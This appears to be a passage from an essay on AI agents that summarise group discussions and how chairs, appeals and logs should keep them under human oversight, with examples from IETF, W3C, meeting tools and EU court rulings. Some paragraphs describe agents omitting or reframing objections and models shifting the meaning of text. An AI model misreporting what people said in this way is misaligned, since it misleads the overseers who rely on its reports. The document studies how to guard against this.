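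As well as changing the warning, a team could try replacing the report's "Decisions" section with one called "Calls made by the chair". The agent may fill this section only with the chair's own words and the time the chair said them. If it finds none, it writes "none found". The IETF's transcripts already have timestamps and its recordings are public, so anyone could check an entry quickly. Rescorla's prompt has no instruction to include timestamps or a section on objections, so B's worry about lost keys would at best be one bullet among the key discussion points.

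### Nottingham's ietf-skill

Nottingham's ietf-skill (2026) is a set of installable plain-text instructions for AI agents that help people follow or contribute to the IETF. Its ietf-interpreting section covers how to work out what a group decided before making any claim about it. The section's central norm is that convergence among vocal participants is a signal, and that nothing is decided until a chair declares it. Polls during a session "just read the room". The agent should not attribute positions to companies, treat an email domain as proof of affiliation, or mistake agreement in a working group for agreement across the IETF. The last of these is a good reason for any report to name the group it describes.

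These norms give an agent more context than Rescorla's single reminder, but one is hard to apply. According to Nottingham's slides, "an uncalled point isn't open". This seems to conflict with the rule that nothing is decided until a chair declares it. He probably means that a group settles many details of a document without a formal call on each, and that an agent should not present all of these as unresolved disputes. If so, an agent that has to sort every point into "decided" or "open" will misclassify many. The agent can avoid this by writing "no call found" and listing any objections.

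Nottingham's slides include no test of how reliably agents follow the skill. Given Rescorla's experience with the prompt, a team that installs the skill should check the output.

### How meeting assistants label decisions

Many teams will get their first reports from a meeting assistant they didn't design. Google's *New ways to customize AI-generated meeting notes* (2026) announced a "Decisions" section in Google Meet's automatic notes, initially in English only. The tool gives each outcome a status, such as Aligned, Needs further discussion, Disagreed or Shelved.

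"Aligned" is a finding that people agree. Google does not explain, in the announcement or on its help page, how many people must speak before the tool applies the label, or how the tool treats people who say nothing. If the backup group had met on Google Meet, the right label would have been "Needs further discussion", not "Aligned", but the chair could not have learned from the label alone that the group needed to discuss lost keys with B.

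Users can switch the section off from a menu during the call, although Google's help page still limits the choice of sections to "Alpha users". The change lasts only for that meeting, and administrators have no specific control over the feature. Limiting who receives the notes may be a more dependable precaution. The host can send them to every invited guest, including people outside the organisation, or only to the hosts and co-hosts. A chair who limits them to hosts and co-hosts can replace "Aligned" with a list of objections and replies before anyone else acts on it. Google warns that the summary can be incomplete or inaccurate.

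Microsoft's equivalent for Teams is an agent called Facilitator, which Microsoft says summarises "key decisions and open questions". The open questions are useful, and B's objection might well appear among them. But somebody still has to decide which points count as decisions, and according to Microsoft's FAQ, customers cannot customise Facilitator, so a team can't instruct it to list only what the chair declared.

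According to the same list, Teams credits the notes to a participant rather than to Facilitator, so a reader may mistake an automatic summary for a colleague's own account. Unless voice recognition is on, remarks by people sharing a meeting room appear under the room's name. Microsoft also states that Facilitator does not use the meeting chat, although elsewhere on the page it advises people to mention finished tasks in the chat so that Facilitator can detect them. A team can check its own set-up by typing an objection into the chat of a trial meeting and seeing whether it appears in the notes.

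Any participant can edit Facilitator's notes during and after the meeting. B could add the missing objection, but the proposer could also delete one, so the chair should review the notes before relying on them. According to Microsoft's documentation, an earlier preview version recapped decisions and open questions halfway through the meeting and again before the end. Those are good times for a report because B is still in the room and can point out that nobody has replied.

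### Instructions from several people

An agent that reports to a chair may also take requests from everyone else. The proposer might ask it to keep the summary positive, and B might ask it to put lost keys at the top. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains a "chain of command" for prioritising and reconciling instructions.

If the team has settled who is in charge of the report, an order of priority can help an agent choose between the proposer's request and B's. It can't help the agent decide how much B's objection should count, because the objection is not an instruction to the agent. An agent that confuses objections with instructions might give the chair's views on encryption more space than B's just because it takes orders from the chair.

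The team should write down who may instruct the agent and about what. A workable rule would let the group set the format and let any member correct the description of their own messages, with a link to the original. Nobody, including the chair, could have another member's objection removed. The agent would treat everything in the thread as material to report, even a sentence phrased as an order.

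### Human note-taking

W3C participants have traditionally taken meeting minutes by hand. In its March 2026 note *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work*, the W3C Advisory Board argues that this lets people step back and interpret how the room understood a discussion. The board fears that leaving the minutes entirely to models would lose this interpretation and introduce misattributions, factual errors and irrelevant detail.

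The note has the endorsement of the board, not of W3C or its members. W3C's *Advisory Board publishes Position Statement on AI in Standards Work* introduces the note's two authors as a self-described AI sceptic and a colleague who is much more optimistic, so the note is not simply a sceptics' complaint. It cites no evidence that scribing improves a group's understanding, but scribing plausibly could. If a scribe types "we prefer the printed recovery key" into a shared document and B says "no, we don't", the group has discovered a disagreement while there is still time to discuss it.

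The reply is that human minutes are often poor. *Automatic Minutes Generation* (Rescorla, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes volunteers who struggle to keep up and do not know whether to record everything or only the decisions. Newcomers lose track of who is speaking, and whoever takes the notes can hardly take part. Rescorla adds on the blog that many people find the minutes so unreliable that they go back to the video. The work can also be exhausting. A member of W3C's accessibility guidelines group wrote on its mailing list in 2025 that they sometimes scribe despite a disability that exempts them, and that it leaves them worn out for the rest of the day.

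These are strong reasons to let software make the record, but they do not address the board's point about interpretation, which concerns what note-taking does for the people in the room. Under Rescorla and colleagues' proposal, the chairs would still receive the transcript as candidate minutes to approve, correct or annotate. Correcting a text, however, is different from deciding what happened before seeing anyone else's version.

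A group can keep some of that exercise with little effort. Before opening the agent's report, the chair of the backup group could write two or three sentences on where the discussion stands and which objections are still open. Chris Lemmons used the IETF's automatic minutes in the same order. On a mailing list, where nobody acts as scribe, writing these sentences may even involve more interpretation than the group does now. If the chair's sentences leave out lost keys and the agent's report lists them first, the chair should go back and read message 10.

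## When the agent's report becomes the decision

Suppose the agent sends the backup group's chair forty reports in a year, and each time the chair makes the decision anybody would have predicted from the report. Formally, the chair made all forty decisions. A critic could argue that the group would have got the same results by letting the agent declare consensus, and would at least have known who was deciding.

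This is the main objection to having an agent only report, and the chair's formal authority doesn't answer it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research showing that people can grow complacent and rely too heavily on software even when they make the final decision. But forty matching calls don't prove the objection, because a chair who had read every message would have made the same calls if the reports were accurate and the discussions simple. The important question is whether the chair would have noticed a bad report. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice, so identifying either requires knowing whether the advice was correct.

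### How a report can settle the call

Omitting an objection probably does the most damage, because the chair can't find the omission by checking the report. If the agent leaves out B's message about lost keys, the chair can follow every link, find every quotation accurate, and still call consensus over an unanswered objection. The links may even make the chair less careful, since a report that cites fifteen of sixteen messages looks thorough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

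Ordering and framing can sway even a chair who has all the facts. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products. Each person rated each product three times: after reading its description, after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and after reading the other. The researchers had made some summaries favourable and some unfavourable. By their estimates, a summary read before the reviews moved attitudes about 0.9 of a point in its own direction on a five-point scale, while one read after the reviews moved them only about 0.4. The reviews had much the same effect whether people read them first or second.

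This experiment differs greatly from chairing a group. The participants were choosing a camera or a dog leash for an imaginary friend and had no colleagues to answer to. The survey also showed them all the reviews, whereas a chair can skip the thread. The effect is not limited to shopping, however. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,004 people. Those who saw an AI summary on a mock search results page reported views on public issues closer to the summary's stance than those who saw no summary.

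An agent can also reframe an objection without anybody wanting it to. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models consistently changed the direction of posts on contested topics, even when explicitly told to preserve the meaning. If an agent turns "anyone who loses the key will lose the backup" into "B raised a question about key management", the chair might reasonably think a line in the manual would deal with it.

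The evidence on headline scores comes from a setting closer to a chair's. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 144 participants read simulated discussion threads. Seeing the percentage of commenters who agreed made people conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. Prose summaries made polarised threads look balanced. The participants were forming their own political opinions, whereas a chair has to judge whether other people have settled theirs. A score of 92 per cent would probably still draw a chair's attention away from B.

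A verdict can also change how much evidence a person demands. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared an AI tool that recommended an answer with one that did not. The recommendations did not make people better at telling cases apart. Without them, people kept a steady, cautious threshold for evidence, while the recommendations acted as a "moving anchor" that could shift people's strategy as they watched the system work. A chair who at first insisted on a measured backup time might accept a guess after the agent has been right for months.

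Time pressure makes all of this more likely. A long thread might take forty minutes to read and the report three. In two experiments with simulated social media, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries improved people's comments but reduced their engagement with the threads. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents take similar short cuts, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These developers resemble chairs more than the shoppers do, because they are professionals overseeing real work. Organisations can add to the pressure by praising chairs who close threads quickly. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes part of overreliance to badly aligned incentives,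 and changing those incentives in its experiment significantly reduced it.

A written finding is also awkward to contradict. A chair who agrees with the report can sign it in a minute, but one who disagrees has to explain why to its readers and will look foolish if the report was right. The participants in these experiments could ignore a summary privately and without consequence, so the results may understate how hard it is for a chair to depart from a report. A group can partly even out the effort by requiring the chair to give written reasons whether or not they agree with the agent.

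### When people overrule the system

People correct these systems, at least when they have the original material in front of them. When the summary and the reviews in Wang and colleagues' experiment pointed in opposite directions, participants changed their attitude 77.5 per cent of the time after reading the reviews, compared with 53.8 per cent after reading the summary.

They were worse at recognising what had influenced them. The summary influenced them more than the reviews did in roughly 28 per cent of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6 per cent. A summary can be influential without being helpful, so this gap may overstate the problem. Still, a chair who says "I only glanced at the report" may be sincere but wrong about how much it mattered.

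Judges are a better comparison with chairs because they have discretion and handle one case after another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their earlier habits, so overreliance is not inevitable. But this doesn't show that the judges caught the tool's mistakes, since they may have stopped following its good advice along with the bad. The same overview cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI system's wrong answer, so experts can be misled too.

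### When software acts on the report

Suppose the backup group's code repository merges a change as soon as the agent's report lists no open objections. The agent misses B's message, so the repository merges the change, and the next release encrypts every backup, even though the chair was on holiday and nobody had said that the group agreed.

In practice this agent now declares consensus, even though its report contains no verdict, and more careful wording would not change that. The same thing happens if a program turns the report's suggested next steps into tasks that other agents complete, or sends a partner organisation a letter announcing the change. The engineer who switched off the old interface could have asked about billing first, but when a script merges a change automatically, nobody has the chance to check.

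Rust's rfcbot also moves proposals forward automatically, but it acts on what members entered themselves, whereas the merge script would act on a model's interpretation of their messages.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in for exceptions. A chair who can reverse a merge afterwards is on the loop. That may be enough for a change the group can undo in an afternoon, if the members agreed to the arrangement beforehand, but it helps little with an action that can't be undone, such as sending a letter.

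For anything harder to undo, the software should wait for a declaration from the chair's own account, and the agent should have no permission to post from that account or to merge the change itself. The drawback is that proposals wait while the chair is away. Someone should also keep a list of every program that reads the report, because a colleague who connects a new one may think of it as a convenience and not notice that it changes how the group makes decisions.

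### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar problem in credit scoring in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company for the data it held on her and for the removal of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

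Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court held that "decision" was broad enough to cover the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The effects were significant because, as the German court that referred the case had found, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it.

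The court also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank generally could not, because it did not have the information. B could end up in a similar position if the chair followed a report without reading the thread. The chair could not explain the ruling on lost keys, and the agent's supplier could reply that the chair had made the ruling.

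SCHUFA is a data protection judgment. Article 22 would not apply to a committee's decision to encrypt backups, even if the chair copied the agent's report word for word, because that decision does not evaluate anyone's personal characteristics. A hiring panel that rejected applicants because of an agent's scores would be much closer to what the judgment covers. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. The CJEU set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Automated decisions can also be lawful if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them, or legislation allows them with suitable safeguards. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law on scoring met that last condition.

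Hamburg's data protection authority nevertheless argued in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) that the ruling had consequences far beyond credit scoring. An Austrian case soon tested this. The public employment service had a tool called AMAS that estimated people's chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, while an adviser had the final say. Two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) that the adviser's final say did not stop the score from being an automated decision. The service had trained advisers to question the score, but the court held that this was not enough because the score might still have been decisive.

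The court held that the score would count as an automated decision if it largely determined which group a person went into, and it sent the case back because the lower court had not established how advisers used the score. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, describe the ruling less conditionally, saying that the court classified the score as an automated decision.

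The lower court ruled in favour of the tool on 1 September 2025. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court found that advisers interviewed each job seeker before assessing them and could correct the score, and that the software could not overwrite their corrections. Offices also tracked corrections so they could intervene if advisers routinely accepted scores. The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, but the court saw no sign that these advisers would do so. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal.

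The ruling is more useful for understanding how a human decision should work than how people behave, since PPC Land gives no figure for how often advisers changed a score. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the service had to delete the data it held for AMAS and that the project has been scrapped, so there will be no more data.

That same month, Austria's data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. noyb, the organisation behind the complaint, says a company had automatically refused the complainant a contract because of the score. That automatic refusal resembles the merge script more than a chair with a report. In a later case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet,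 the CJEU limited the use of trade secrets to avoid explaining a score. heise online's *ECJ* reports that an authority or court must weigh the secret against the person's right to information.

### Remedies and their costs

A chair can read the open objections before any summary. Wang and colleagues' results support this order, and also suggest reading the objectors' own messages, since the reviews kept their influence wherever they appeared in the order. This takes a few minutes per objection. In the same estimates, an unfavourable summary shown first moved attitudes by about 1.5 points and a favourable one by only about 0.3, perhaps because ratings had more room to fall. A chair who starts with the objections may therefore be slow to find consensus, but for most groups that is better than finding it too quickly. Because the agent compiles the list of objections, reading it first won't reveal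 any that the agent left out.

If the agent gives no verdict, there is no moving anchor or headline score. The agent can still be useful without one: in Córdova and colleagues' experiment, groups chose better with the help of a facilitator that could not see the candidates' ratings, although the experiment did not compare it with one that gave verdicts. But the chair loses a second opinion that might have caught a mistake. A group that wants a second opinion could have the agent record a verdict that stays hidden until the chair has drafted a ruling, and have the chair reread the thread if the two differ. Austria's safeguards for AMAS similarly treated the score as a second opinion, according to NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025).

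The chair could also write the reasons for a call without AI help and with the report closed. Heseltine and colleagues found that people's comments became more similar to an AI summary they had seen, so a chair who drafts with the report open may echo it. Writing the reasons is also a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people think before they accept a system's advice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* mentions such steps among the ways to reduce overreliance. Writing the reasons might take half an hour for a contested call, and longer for a chair working in a second language. Nottingham counts translation among the benefits of AI in standards work, so the rule should allow AI translation. The evidence for this rule is indirect, and a chair determined to rubber-stamp the report could still paraphrase it from memory.

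Objectors can check how the agent summarised their views. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) showed participants an AI summary of their own opinion, asked whether it captured their view well enough, and let them rewrite it if not. A group could copy that procedure almost unchanged. The agent has to write to everyone, including people it found no objection from, or an objector it overlooked would hear nothing. B could answer "I found no objection from you. Is that right?" in seconds, which makes this the easiest check on omissions. But everyone gets another message, and some people will use it to restart the argument. Silence doesn't confirm a summary, and B might leave the question to an AI assistant. Nottingham observes that people's understanding of consensus increasingly comes through language models.

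Somebody other than the chair could read a random sample of threads in full before looking at the reports. This is the only remedy here that would reveal roughly how often the agent leaves something out, including objections from people who have since stopped taking part. The case for it is based on arithmetic rather than experiments. If one report in ten omits an objection, a careful reader of 20 threads has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one omission. If the rate is one in fifty, the chance is only 33 per cent. Reading 20 threads at 40 minutes each takes more than 13 hours, so a small group would do better to read its few most important threads in full and rely on the messages to objectors for the rest.

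### Signs of rubber-stamping

The obvious measure is how often the chair departs from the report. If the agent gives no verdict, departures include correcting an entry, adding an objection from the thread or reaching a result that a reader of the report would not have expected.

A low rate of departure from the agent's reports does not by itself show whether the chair is checking them. Suppose five reports in a hundred leave out an open objection. A careful chair who catches all five departs from 5 per cent of the reports. A chair who trusts all the faulty reports but overrules five sound ones out of irritation has the same rate. If the agent improves until it omits an objection only once in a hundred reports, the careful chair's rate falls to 1 per cent, which looks from outside like growing laziness. The share of faulty reports that the chair corrected and the share of sound ones that the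 chair wrongly changed are more useful figures. The sample of fully read threads can supply both.

Other signs are easier to collect. The chair may post declarations within minutes of receiving long reports, repeat the report's phrases when giving reasons, never open the linked messages, or ask only the questions that the agent suggested. Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, a chair who followed the discussion as it happened has little need to open the links. Several signs together justify asking the chair to explain, without the report, why an objection did not prevail.

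A group can also test the chair, if the chair has agreed to occasional tests. A colleague softens one objection in a report, keeps the link to the original message, and reveals the change before the chair posts anything. The change should be obvious to a chair who opens the link. A chair who normally catches four out of five such changes would miss three in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, so three misses are good evidence that the chair is relying on the agent's wording. Removing an objection altogether is a harder test, and it is fair only if the group expects its chair to read the whole thread.

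## Who answers for the call and how it is appealed

Suppose the backup group's chair reads the whole thread, catches every planted change, and declares rough consensus for encryption over B's objection about lost keys. B still thinks the ruling is wrong. Because a person made it, B knows whom to ask for reasons and, in most organisations, where to appeal. B should still know both if an agent makes the call or writes the report behind it, so the way organisations review human chairs is a sensible standard for agents too.

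### How people challenge a human chair

RFC 2026, *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), describes how B would appeal in the IETF. B would start by talking to the chair. If that doesn't settle the matter, B can go to the Area Director responsible for the group, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the committee of Area Directors that approves IETF documents, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate oversight committee.

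Anyone may appeal, including people who never took part in the working group. Under RFC 2026, a person can argue either that the group did not adequately consider their views or that it made a technical mistake serious enough to jeopardize the quality or integrity of its work. B could claim the first if nobody had replied about lost keys. If the group discussed the problem properly and still disagreed with B, B would need the second, which is much harder to show.

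B has two months to appeal from the day the decision becomes public. The IESG (2025) also requires an appeal to name the decision, the grounds and the remedy, and lets people appeal a refusal to process their appeal. BTW Media's *RFC 2026 and the rights of an objector* points out that even to begin, the objector has to work out which message was the operative decision and distinguish the complaint from the continuing debate on the list. An agent that posts "looks like we're aligned" halfway down a thread would make that harder.

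W3C staff have 90 days to mediate a formal objection by looking for an outcome that nobody objects to. If they fail, they write a report setting out both sides for a Council made up of members of W3C's advisory and technical boards and the chief executive or a delegate. The Council either overrules the objection, which lets the decision stand, or sustains it, which cancels the decision. It can suggest a repair but can't impose one. W3C's template for the Council's report calls for a rationale that addresses each argument in the objection, a list of who took part, and the vote count if they voted. Members who disagree may add a minority opinion.

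Wikipedia editors who dispute the closing of a discussion can ask the community to review it. A Wikipedia essay on closing discussions, which editors wrote and which has no official force, advises closers to describe what the participants decided and not to make their own decision. Editors call it a "supervote" when a closer puts a personal view above the discussion. For extremely contentious questions, the essay recommends a panel, typically of three administrators.

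### Deciding afresh or checking that the call was reasonable

B's chances on appeal depend heavily on what the reviewer asks. A reviewer who decides afresh asks whether a lost backup is worse than a stolen one, and may agree with B. B will lose before a reviewer who asks only whether a sensible chair could have ruled as this one did, because both rulings were defensible.

Wikipedia is closer to the second approach. Its editors normally accept a closer's judgment if it is reasonable and does not look like a supervote. W3C's Council is in between. It should aim for the correct decision for the web, and it may investigate. But it should also give weight to a decision that a group reached by consensus, and the objector has to convince the Council.

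The IETF's rules let the IESG and the IAB choose how to resolve an appeal. According to the IAB's *Appeals*, the IAB can annul an IESG decision, which restores the situation that existed before it, but cannot make the decision in the IESG's place. The IAB's ruling on whether people followed the procedures is final.

The first appeal from an agent's ruling should go to a person who decides the question afresh. If an agent rules against B and the reviewer asks only whether the ruling was reasonable, it can stand without any person having decided that a stolen disk is worse than a lost key. If B appeals again, the next reviewer can defer to the person who heard the first appeal, as reviewers usually do with a human chair. They have good reasons to defer to a chair, who watched the discussion and was trusted by the group to make the ruling. If reviewers reopened every close call, nobody would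 take the first ruling seriously.

This takes more work than a quick check for reasonableness, and a group that adopted an agent to save its chair's time may resent it. But only contested calls reach an appeal, and those calls require somebody to choose.

### The dispute over ML-KEM

A dispute over a draft in the TLS working group has tested the IETF's procedure hard since April 2025. The group maintains Transport Layer Security, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and is preparing it for quantum computers that could break today's methods. ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST standardised in August 2024, lets two computers agree on a secret key and should resist attacks by quantum computers. The hybrid version combines ML-KEM with an older method, so an eavesdropper has to break both. The disputed draft describes how to use ML-KEM alone.

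The draft would not make that the default. It would be informational, and its registry entry would carry an N, meaning that the IETF makes no statement about the mechanism's suitability. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, defends publication because it gives people who choose this option a stable specification. Other supporters point to government customers who ask for it and to software that already implements it. Opponents reply that keeping the older method adds almost no overhead, that ML-KEM is new enough to have undiscovered weaknesses, and that readers will take an IETF document as an endorsement regardless of the registry entry.

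In April 2025 two of the group's chairs, Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, asked whether the group should adopt the draft as a work item. *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (Bernstein, 2025) records that a third chair, Deirdre Connolly, had written the draft and recused herself. Two weeks after asking, Salowey and Turner declared consensus to adopt it. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who opposes the draft, complained the same day.

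The group then held three "last calls" (the IETF's term for final requests for comments) on whether to publish. The table gives the numbers that people on each side have put forward.

| Question | Counts | Chairs' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the draft? April 2025 | Area Director: 23 for, 6 against, 1 ambivalent. Bernstein: 20 for, 2 conditionally for, 7 against | Consensus to adopt |
| Publish it? Late 2025 | No figures from the chairs, who wrote that the largest number wanted to publish it as it was | No consensus |
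| Publish it? February 2026 | No figures from the chairs. Bernstein: 21 for, 22 against | The author had to deal with three issues before they could judge |
| Publish it? June to July 2026 | Chairs: more for than against, and "roughly 7/10" in a selected group | Rough consensus |

The two counts of the adoption call are almost the same. They would match exactly if Bernstein left out the draft's author and counted the ambivalent person as opposed. The two sides disagreed about whether a majority of about three to one amounted to consensus when the minority's objection concerned security.

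Bernstein waited more than six months for anyone above the chairs to rule officially on that question. Paul Wouters, the Area Director responsible for the group, had defended the chairs at once, citing 67 responses and a few dissenting opinions, although he later counted only 30 participants. In June 2025 Bernstein sent a formal complaint as a link to a PDF, in which he refused to let the IETF post modified versions of his text. Everyone who contributes to the IETF grants it that right, so Wouters asked him to resubmit. Bernstein insisted that the complaint was already valid.

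The IESG (2025) backed Wouters on this and denied the appeal without considering whether there had been consensus, but it rejected one of his reasons, that Bernstein's email account filtered incoming messages. Four weeks later, answering a second appeal, the IESG (2025) decided that it was still unresolved whether the chairs had properly called rough consensus, and asked Wouters to answer that question.

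He was an awkward choice because he had publicly sided with the chairs in April. But he listed by name everyone he had counted, summarised the arguments for and against, and explained how much weight he gave them, so people who distrusted him could check his work. He noted that nobody had found a basic flaw in ML-KEM and that the IETF still allows the older methods on their own. An adopted document could also carry a warning. He concluded that the remaining objections rested on opinions about risk that other participants did not share, and that the chairs had been right.

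Bernstein appealed to the IAB in April 2026 and lost on 30 June. *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Wouters, 2026) quotes the board's later clarification. The IAB had not found that the chairs exceeded their discretion, or determined that consensus was absent. It had found that the Area Director's first description of the adoption call "did not accurately describe the record", though a more precise one had followed, and it stressed that this was not a finding of bad faith. The ruling therefore doesn't show whether the IAB's members would have found consensus themselves, which is normal for a review of this kind.

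The chairs had not published a tally. After the second last call, Bernstein went through the mailing list and published the names and words of the people he had counted on each side. By his reading, about 20 of the 22 opponents had fundamental objections that small edits could not meet, and the chairs' list of three issues hid this. Bernstein was a committed opponent himself, but he included links with his count.

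Salowey declared rough consensus on 19 July 2026, after the third last call. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that the "roughly 7/10" covered people who were already taking part or had demonstrated expertise. Within hours, Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's post-quantum team and had opposed publication in February, asked for the numbers and the method. Salowey replied that the emails were public, that no threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs would not release any further analysis.

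The chairs had reason to look beyond the totals. Gutmann (2026), in the same email thread, writes that both sides had tried to stack what was effectively a vote. A contributor to *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* argues that chairs need not heed dozens of people who join in July just to register opposition, and Resnick's example of the hundred recruits supports that argument. However, counting only established participants also excludes newcomers who have a real point. Nottingham and Resnick's draft would have callers disregard a person's history with the group.

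Ivezic, who founded a consulting firm in this field, calls the group's answer defensible and blames the counting. That seems fair. Once the chairs published a fraction, people were bound to ask how they had chosen the denominator, and the fraction doesn't explain why the case for keeping the older method failed. The chairs' decision to adopt the draft is easier to defend. Nottingham and Resnick hold that a chair doesn't need consensus to adopt a draft as a work item, and that a lack of consensus isn't a valid reason to appeal a decision that doesn't require it. On that view, the chairs invited over a year of appeals by declaring a consensus they didn't need.

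The IESG opened an IETF-wide last call on 30 July, with comments due by 13 August. As of 1 August, Ivezic had found no appeal against the July declaration. A working copy of the draft, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), was still labelled an Internet-Draft in September, which suggests the IETF had not yet published it as an RFC.

### The record that made review possible

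All of this review depended on a public archive of signed, dated emails. Wouters could name 30 people, Bernstein could count the responses to a call when the chairs had not, and the IAB could compare an official's first description with what participants had written. IETF officials may discuss an appeal privately, but the IESG holds that they must publish the decision and their reasons.

The archive omits messages that moderators block. In a complaint about a related draft on digital signatures, Bernstein writes that the chairs blocked one of his objections from the list. The contributor who defends the chairs says Bernstein repeatedly refuses to follow the rules for IETF email lists. Whoever is right, a person or an agent recounting positions from the archive would miss that objection. A group should therefore keep the messages its moderators hold back, even if only reviewers can read them.

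The archive also can't show how the chairs weighed what they read, so the argument over that part of the July declaration soon became one about whether to trust them. An agent could do better in one respect, because the group can publish the agent's instructions, such as a rule to discount people who joined after 1 June, and argue about them before the call. But published instructions don't prove that the model followed them.

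### Duties under three arrangements

Nottingham and Resnick want explanations for contested decisions, and they also want groups to record every consensus decision. An unrecorded decision can still be valid, but somebody has to produce the record, and the caller "remains responsible for being able to cite their determinations". These duties are a reasonable starting point for dividing the work between a person and an agent. In the table, the "responsible person" is a named member who has accepted the job, usually the chair.

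| | Agent reports, chair declares | Agent makes a provisional call | Agent declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives reasons | The chair, in the declaration | The agent names the objections it thinks the group has answered, and the chair gives reasons if anyone disagrees | The agent posts its grounds, and the responsible person confirms or withdraws any contested call, with reasons |
| Who answers objectors | The chair | The chair, once an objection arrives | The responsible person |
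| What the group logs | Model version, instructions, input and output, plus the chair's reasons | The same, plus who received the notice, when the window opened and closed, and every reply | The same, plus when the call took effect and what people or software did because of it |
| Who hears appeals | Someone other than the chair | The chair rules on an objection afresh, and someone else hears an appeal from that ruling | A person who neither set up the agent nor confirmed the call, deciding afresh |
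| Whether action waits | Until the chair declares | Until the window closes without an objection | Not unless the group adds a delay |
| Who can withdraw the agent's role | The chair or the group | The chair can suspend it, and the group can end it | Any member can suspend it until the group decides |

When the agent only reports, B deals with the chair throughout. The chair made the declaration, so the chair can't answer a complaint by saying that the report left something out. B should still be able to see the report. If it understated the objection about lost keys, that may be the best evidence that the chair never considered the actual objection.

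Under a provisional call, objecting takes much less effort than appealing. If B writes "the problem of lost keys is still open" before the window closes, the call has no effect and the matter goes to the chair. The agent must not rule that B's message is too late, off-topic or repetitive, because it would then be judging challenges to its own call. The procedure works less well for a member who sees the notice after the window has closed. The group should let that member appeal on the same terms as anyone else, and the reviewer shouldn't treat the member's silence as agreement.

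When the agent declares consensus, an appeal doesn't necessarily stop the work. The IAB ruled on the adoption of the ML-KEM draft more than 14 months after the chairs' call, when the third last call on publishing it had begun. Bernstein also asked the IETF to delay the last call on the signature draft until the appeals ended, and the IETF (2026) lists that draft as approved on 8 July.

A slow appeal did little damage there, because a draft moving through committees can still be stopped. But if the agent declares consensus on Monday, the backup program is released on Tuesday, and the reviewer agrees with B on Friday, some users will already have encrypted backups and no spare key. A group could delay any action that is hard to undo until the time for appeals has passed, and let routine changes go ahead. Two months would be far too long for a team of twelve, but three working days might be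 enough.

Somebody also has to repair the damage when an appeal succeeds. W3C's template has a section for this. If an overturned decision has already had consequences, the Council should suggest how to mitigate them, and the objection isn't fully addressed until someone has mitigated them. For the backup group, that might mean a new release with encryption turned off and a message to everyone who had installed the old one. Before the group lets an agent declare consensus, it should name the person who would do this work.

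Withdrawing the agent's role should be easier than granting it. If a human chair behaves badly, the group may have to consider the person's feelings and standing, but it can suspend an agent within a minute and restore it a week later. If any one member can suspend the agent, someone who is losing an argument could abuse that power. The harm is small as long as a human chair can take over, and the log will record who suspended the agent and when.

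### What the log must contain

A log should let a reviewer who has never used the agent reconstruct what it read and wrote. For the backup discussion, that means:

- the exact version of the model, since a product name can cover several, and any settings that affect its output
- the full instructions, with the date of the last change and who made it
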